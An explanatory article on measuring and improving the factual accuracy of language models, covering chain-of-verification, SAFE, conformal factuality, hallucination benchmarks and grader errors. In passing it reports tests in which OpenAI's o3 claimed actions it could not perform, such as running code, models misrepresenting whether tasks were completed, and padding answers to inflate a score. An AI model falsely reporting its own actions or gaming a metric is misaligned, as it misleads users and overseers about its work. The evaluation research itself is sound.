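A model can avoid having to choose by drafting first and then checking every claim in the draft. In 2023 Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta proposed a method called chain-of-verification, which doesn't need search. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers each question separately, and rewrites the draft to match the answers. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York might include Hillary Clinton. When asked only where Clinton was born, it correctly answers Chicago, so it can remove her from the list.

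Answering separately helps because a model tends to repeat its draft's mistakes when the draft is in its input. In the experiments, the method raised the accuracy of claims in biographies from about 56% to 71%. It works only when the weights contain the right answer but the model failed to use it while writing, so it will not correct a birth year that the model never learned or learned wrongly.

Search can catch some of those errors. SAFE, a program that Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, splits a text into separate claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "He won the bout", for instance, has to name the boxer and the bout. For each claim, a language model writes up to five Google queries, using earlier results to choose the next, and then decides whether the results support the claim. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE agreed with human raters 72%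 of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. It also cost less than a twentieth as much as the raters.

SAFE reads only the short extracts shown in search results, which are usually enough to check encyclopedia facts. But Fan and colleagues note that it can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a footnote or table, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. They tested it on research claims, for which extracts are least informative. Its judgments of whether the source supported the claim matched people's 81.8% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the judge they built, which reads the full documents.

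### Removing claims to reach a chosen error rate

None of these checks guarantees anything about the finished text. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford introduced conformal factuality, a method that provides a guarantee by deleting doubtful claims. It needs a confidence score for each claim, such as how often the claim appears when the model answers the same question repeatedly, and a set of sample texts in which people have marked every claim as true or false.

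Suppose there are nine sample biographies of boxers. For each one, find the highest score that any false claim received. This is the bar that would have been just high enough to remove every error from that biography. In order, the nine bars might be

0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.85

If n is the number of samples and α is the acceptable chance that a text contains any false claim, the threshold is the kth lowest bar, where

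k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For an 80% chance of an error-free text, α is 0.2 and k is 10 × 0.8, or 8. The eighth lowest bar is 0.60, so the program deletes every claim that scores 0.60 or less. For a 90% chance, k is 9 and the threshold rises to 0.85. Here is what would happen to a draft about the British boxer from the Olympic question:

| Claim | Score | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
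| He boxed at the 1960 Olympics | 0.95 | Kept | Kept |
| He was a light welterweight | 0.90 | Kept | Kept |
| He defeated Vazik Kazarian | 0.70 | Kept | Deleted |
| His year of birth | 0.55 | Deleted | Deleted |

The guarantee follows from an argument about rank. The new biography also has a bar, but it is unknown. If the biography is the same kind of text as the nine samples, its bar is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions when all ten are ranked. A false claim survives the 0.60 threshold only if the new bar is higher than 0.60, which puts it in one of the top two positions. The chance of that is 20%. The argument works even if the confidence scores are poor, though the program will then have to delete more of the text.

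The guarantee assumes that the new text is like the samples. Someone who sets the threshold using biographies of champions and then applies it to forgotten amateurs loses the guarantee, because the model may be just as confident about the amateurs and wrong much more often. The guarantee is also an average over many texts, so it can hold overall while failing badly for one group. Strict guarantees also need many samples. For a 95% chance of no errors, k would be 10, but there are only nine bars, so the program would have to delete everything. Avoiding this would take at least 19 sample texts.

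Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, trivia and mathematics, and could guarantee that 80% to 90% of texts would be free of errors while keeping most of what the model wrote. But in the example, the program deleted the boxer's year of birth, which was the only thing the user needed. Deleting claims can make a text more accurate, but it doesn't help the model answer questions it couldn't answer before.

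### Questions with no page to find

Some questions aren't answered on any single page, even though all the facts needed to answer them are available. Adding up three birth years is easy, but explaining why a country's boxers did worse at one Olympics than at the previous one would require weighing results, injuries, selection disputes and what the sport's historians have argued. An agent could give a sound citation for every sentence and still reach a bad conclusion because it left out the most important cause, and a checker that takes one claim at a time would not detect the omission.

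General statements raise a similar problem. To support "most historians blame the selectors", a model would have to survey the historians, because a link to one who blames the selectors proves very little. Few retrieval systems read enough to do this, and the five searches that SAFE allows aren't enough. Agents may well get better at it, since the material exists and a patient researcher could work through it.

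Searching more won't find a fact that nobody has written down, or that survives only in a register no one has put online. If the Moroccan boxer's birth year is one of these, an agent can't easily tell whether the record doesn't exist or whether it searched for the wrong spelling of his name. It can accurately report that it didn't find a date, and perhaps suggest an archive where someone could look.

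## What the measurements show about accuracy

No single number describes how accurate language models are. Since 2025, evaluators have found that one leading model got about one in eight hard questions wrong, that about one in a hundred of another model's claims was false, and that almost half of chatbots' answers about the news had a significant problem. These results are compatible because the evaluators chose different questions, counted different things as errors, and didn't all let the models search.

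### Short questions from memory

In the simplest tests, models answer questions about single facts without using search. OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024 with 4,326 questions, each with a single undisputed answer. It includes only questions for which at least one of several answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. No model OpenAI tested got half of the questions right. GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong, and didn't answer the rest.

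OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, made more errors than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The table compares the three models.

| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. These figures fit the explanation that o3 tried to answer more questions. If the models abstained whenever their answers were counted as neither right nor wrong, o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 only 63%. The explanation doesn't work for o4-mini, a smaller model that gave fewer right answers than o1 and more wrong ones.

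Candid.Technology also described tests by the research lab Transluce in which o3 often produced claims that it had done things it couldn't do, such as running Python code. Four months later, OpenAI reported significant progress in reducing hallucinations with GPT-5.

In September 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions with duplicates removed and wrong reference answers corrected. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 54.5% of these right and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, got 72.1%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model answered the other questions falsely or abstained, but Gemini 3 Pro rarely abstained on other tests, so it probably gave false answers to most of the questions it missed.

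Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, from December 2025, covers more kinds of task. Its overall score is the average accuracy on four tests: closed-book questions, questions that require search, questions about images, and answers that must stay faithful to a supplied document. The closed-book test has 2,104 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 68.8%, and image questions generally had the lowest scores. The suite gives no credit for abstaining, so the remaining 31.2% can include abstentions as well as false answers.

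### A test that penalizes guessing

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a harder closed-book test that takes into account whether models decline to answer. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A program generated the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case from 2020.

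The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades the answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coke made from coal, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Artificial Analysis calculates two main scores from these grades:

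net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The net score ranges from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right.

At launch, 33 of the 36 models had a net score of zero or below. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, answering about 36% of the questions correctly and 31% incorrectly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each got 39% right, more than any other model, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all the questions.

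Scores have risen a lot since then. On the late 2026 leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which subtracts the 12% it got wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than half of the 21% of questions it didn't answer fully correctly.

A "hallucination rate" in a headline is easy to misread because people calculate it in different ways. Three common methods would give the following rates for Fable 5.2 if it abstained on the 9% of questions that it got neither right nor wrong.

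| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 12 / 91 | 13% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions it didn't get right | 12 / 21 | 57% |

Artificial Analysis uses the last of these. The 57% rate applies only to the one-fifth of questions that Fable 5.2 couldn't answer correctly.

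Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4% each, but their accuracy can't be higher than about 65%. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, at different reasoning settings, so neither Gemini model can have a net score above 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, a model that got 65% right would get about 1.4% wrong and have a net score of just under 64.

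(Carbon hallucinated more than Argon in the figures that Franzen reported when Google announced it. The two are level here, so the reasoning setting or the version of the test probably makes a difference.)

Anthropic's model leads on net score because it answers more questions correctly, and Google's models lead on hallucination rate because they usually abstain when they can't answer correctly. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, as in OpenAI's proposal for a 75% confidence threshold, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36, or 43. Gemini 4 would score about 61 with an accuracy of 65%, and still 44 with an accuracy of only 50%.

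A low hallucination rate isn't evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, probably because it declines most of the questions.

### Why old and new scores don't match

Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1 in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy. Most models now have lower net scores, although the models haven't changed.

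Suppose a model got 3,600 of the original 6,000 questions right and 600 wrong, and abstained on the other 1,800. Its accuracy would be 60% and its net score 50. If Artificial Analysis then removed 1,000 questions that this model had got right, its accuracy would fall to 52% and its net score to 40. Its hallucination rate would stay at 25%, because the numbers of wrong answers and abstentions wouldn't change.

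Subtracting a 2025 net score from a 2026 one therefore isn't a sound way to measure progress, but accuracy has clearly improved. The best accuracy rose from 39% on the original questions to 79% on a set without the easiest ones, so the real improvement is probably larger than 40 percentage points.

The change in Google's hallucination rate is also too large for the new questions to explain. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025. Less than a year later, the Gemini 4 models had a rate of about 4%. Not every developer's rate fell. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the first half of 2026, got 57% of the original questions right but had a hallucination rate of 86%, slightly higher than GPT-5's.

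### Claims in longer answers

Evaluators usually grade each claim in a longer answer separately. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a model-written biography into short claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports, now usually called claim-level accuracy. ChatGPT scored 58%, and models generally did worse on less famous people.

LongFact, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published along with SAFE, has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. To stop models from scoring well by writing very little, the researchers also rewarded answers that provided enough information. They chose a number of true claims, K, that a reader might want, and combined two figures:

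precision = true claims / all claims

recall = true claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If K is 64, an answer with four true claims and no false ones has a precision of 100% but a recall of 6%, and scores 12%. An answer with 60 true claims and 6 false ones scores 92%. Somebody has to choose K, and a model can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant details until it has made K true claims.

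Other ways of grading reward long answers even more. HealthBench Professional, one of OpenAI's health tests, gives points for meeting a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

The claims language models make in ordinary conversations are now mostly accurate. Aigazine reported this finding from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a document about the model's safety testing. OpenAI used thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access graded the answers.

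| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These rates are far lower than FActScore's 42% for ChatGPT, partly because FActScore tests biographies of obscure people, which users don't usually request. The middle row also shows that a newer model can be less accurate than the one before it.

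Fewer than one in a hundred of GPT-5.2's claims were false, but about one in seventeen of its answers contained a major error. If errors were independent, answers of only seven or eight claims each would produce that rate. Most ChatGPT answers are probably longer, which suggests either that errors tend to occur together or that many false claims were too minor to count as major errors.

### Conversations that users had flagged

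OpenAI's 2026 system cards rely on a harder test. OpenAI collects conversations in which users of its earlier models reported a factual error, and has a new model answer the same prompts. OpenAI then checks whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat errors that had been reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially with little reasoning. For an earlier pair of models, Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations.

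OpenAI warns that models make far more errors in these conversations than in normal use. The choice of conversations may also exaggerate how much models have improved. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different questions. If OpenAI tests both on questions where users caught the old model's mistakes, the new model will look better. This matters less when neither model being compared wrote the flagged answers.

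OpenAI took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and used another model to label the results. From these, OpenAI predicted that Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent whether it had completed a task about 30% less often. Some other kinds of misbehavior increased, but OpenAI described the overall rate of fabricated facts as very low.

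OpenAI has reported its largest gains on financial, medical and legal questions. According to Peters, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in these areas. On financial, medical and legal prompts, van Weelie reported that GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer answers with at least one error than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a 62% reduction for GPT-5.6 Luna, which became the default model for free users, and also reports that the new Sol makes better use of the sources it finds. The 52.5% figure can't be combined with the later ones to calculate a total reduction, because it counts false claims and they count answers with at least one error.

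OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%, where lower is better. The roughly threefold difference matches a statement elsewhere in the announcement that Astra was three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities, so the benchmark seems to measure whether a model is right about what it can do rather than its factual accuracy in general.

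Some evaluators now give no credit to work that contains a fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis applies this rule to material hallucinations in Harvey LAB-AA, its test of 120 legal tasks. Kalai and colleagues wanted developers to make a similar change to their main benchmarks.

### The same question again

A model that usually answers a question correctly may still get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this inconsistency in November 2026, using tasks that most people find easy. One task is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

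The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a task. To pass a family, a model has to get each of the four versions right on all four attempts, 16 correct answers in all. The best model passed 92.4% of the families, and the top five averaged 85.8%. Among the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models that the researchers highlighted, the weakest passed 18.6%.

On a single attempt, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. If a model with 98% accuracy made its errors at random, it would pass about 72% of the families (0.98¹⁶). The best model passed far more, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few families. This helps users because errors that recur in the same kind of task are easier to anticipate than errors that could occur anywhere.

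The exam is a weaker test of factual knowledge than its title might suggest. Among all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The other tasks include arithmetic, following rules and questions with false premises. Trouble counting objects doesn't make a model's biographies less accurate, but a model that miscounts objects might also misread a chart and report the wrong number.

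### Answers about the news

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit of chatbots' answers about current events. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, then graded more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. Some of the chatbots still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.

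The 45% figure includes true statements with poor sources and answers that lacked context, although it is often quoted as an error rate. The 20% figure is closer to what this report means by hallucination. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, which raised the average. The journalists collected the answers in May and June 2025, before GPT-5 and well before Gemini 4, so the results describe products that have since changed a great deal.

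*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a longer project that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began in 2026. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple questions of fact, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers graded the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and balance.

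Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. In the most interesting errors, chatbots presented an old policy or figure as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. For someone checking whether they are entitled to a benefit, such an answer may be as harmful as an invented one.

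With only 22 questions, the project can't measure how often chatbots are wrong in general. Its strength is that it asked each question more than once, since a chatbot might happen to answer well on a single try. In a few cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

### Invented citations

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained about 120 decisions in May 2025 and more than 500 by early November.

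This looks inconsistent with the Stanford study that Gubailovsky reported, in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. Owen Queen and a colleague published that study in November 2026, after testing 20 models for 50 weaknesses that earlier papers had described.

Both results can be right. Charlotin counts cases, not the share of filings with invented citations. If ten times as many people used AI to write their filings, and each filing was 80% less likely to contain an invented citation, the number of bad filings would still double. The count can also rise because judges now know what to look for, and it may not reflect the newest models, because courts take months to rule and some people use old or free models. The database is good evidence that people keep submitting AI-written text without checking it, but it can't show whether newer models invent more citations or fewer.

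Models can also cite a real source for a false claim, as HalluHard showed, so the fact that they now almost never invent references isn't evidence that they describe their sources accurately.

### When the grader is wrong

Most large tests now use a language model as the grader because human grading is slow and expensive. Jackson and colleagues compared several models with human graders and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with them most closely. Short answers are fairly easy to grade, but claims in longer texts are harder because the grader has to find evidence and decide whether it is sufficient. When OpenAI had people review its grader's judgments for GPT-5, the reviewers agreed with 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did.

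Grading mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader catches 90% of false claims but also rejects 2% of true ones. If 40% of a model's claims are false, the grader will report

0.9 × 40% + 0.02 × 60% = 37.2%

which is close to the truth. If only 1% of the claims are false, it will report

0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.9%

The reported error rate is nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the reported errors are the grader's own mistakes. A small difference in score between two very accurate models might therefore arise only because the grader makes more mistakes on one model's style of writing.

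Some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so a model could score 100% only by repeating those mistakes, which it might do if it had seen the test during training.

### Leaked questions and hard questions

Developers can accidentally train on published questions, as happened with TruthfulQA, so evaluators keep some questions private. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Leaks would have raised the public scores, so this is strong evidence that they didn't help the models much as a group, although one developer's model could still have an unfair advantage that doesn't show in the average.

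Keeping a test's questions private doesn't prevent developers from training for that style of question. A company could generate thousands of similar questions from the same reference works without seeing the real ones. If the model learns the facts from this training, it becomes more useful, but its score will overstate how well it knows subjects outside the test.

Almost every test described here also favors hard questions. Kelly and colleagues began with tasks on which at least one of five models had failed in four attempts. This makes sense because a test that every model passes can't show which models are better, but it means the scores don't measure error rates in everyday use.

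Selecting difficult questions can also create the appearance of progress. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and has a 90% chance of getting each one right on any attempt. An evaluator who keeps only the questions it got wrong will have about 100. If the model answers those again, it will get about 90 right, and so would a newer model of equal ability. The newer model's score would look like a breakthrough compared with the old model's original score of zero on those questions. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by retesting the old model. The effect is small for facts a model has never learned, because it will usually get those wrong every time.

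### Which trends are firm

The rise in closed-book accuracy is the best-supported trend. It appears in SimpleQA Verified, FACTS and AA-Omniscience, which different people wrote from different material. It is too large to be explained by grading mistakes, and on AA-Omniscience it continued after Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions.

There is no comparable trend in abstention. Google reduced its models' hallucination rate from 88% to about 4% between two generations, while OpenAI's rate rose slightly between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best overall model in late 2026 still guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. These changes depend on what a developer rewards, so one company's improvement is a poor predictor of another's, or even of its own next model's.

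Longer answers have almost certainly become more accurate too, but it is harder to tell by how much. Most of OpenAI's 2026 results compare a new model with the previous one and don't give the absolute error rate, which people need to know when deciding whether to check a chatbot's work.

The evidence about everyday use is the weakest. The broadcasters' answers are from mid-2025, and the court database doesn't include filings without errors. Full Fact plans to publish more assessments over the next year, which could show whether the same kinds of questions still produce outdated answers.
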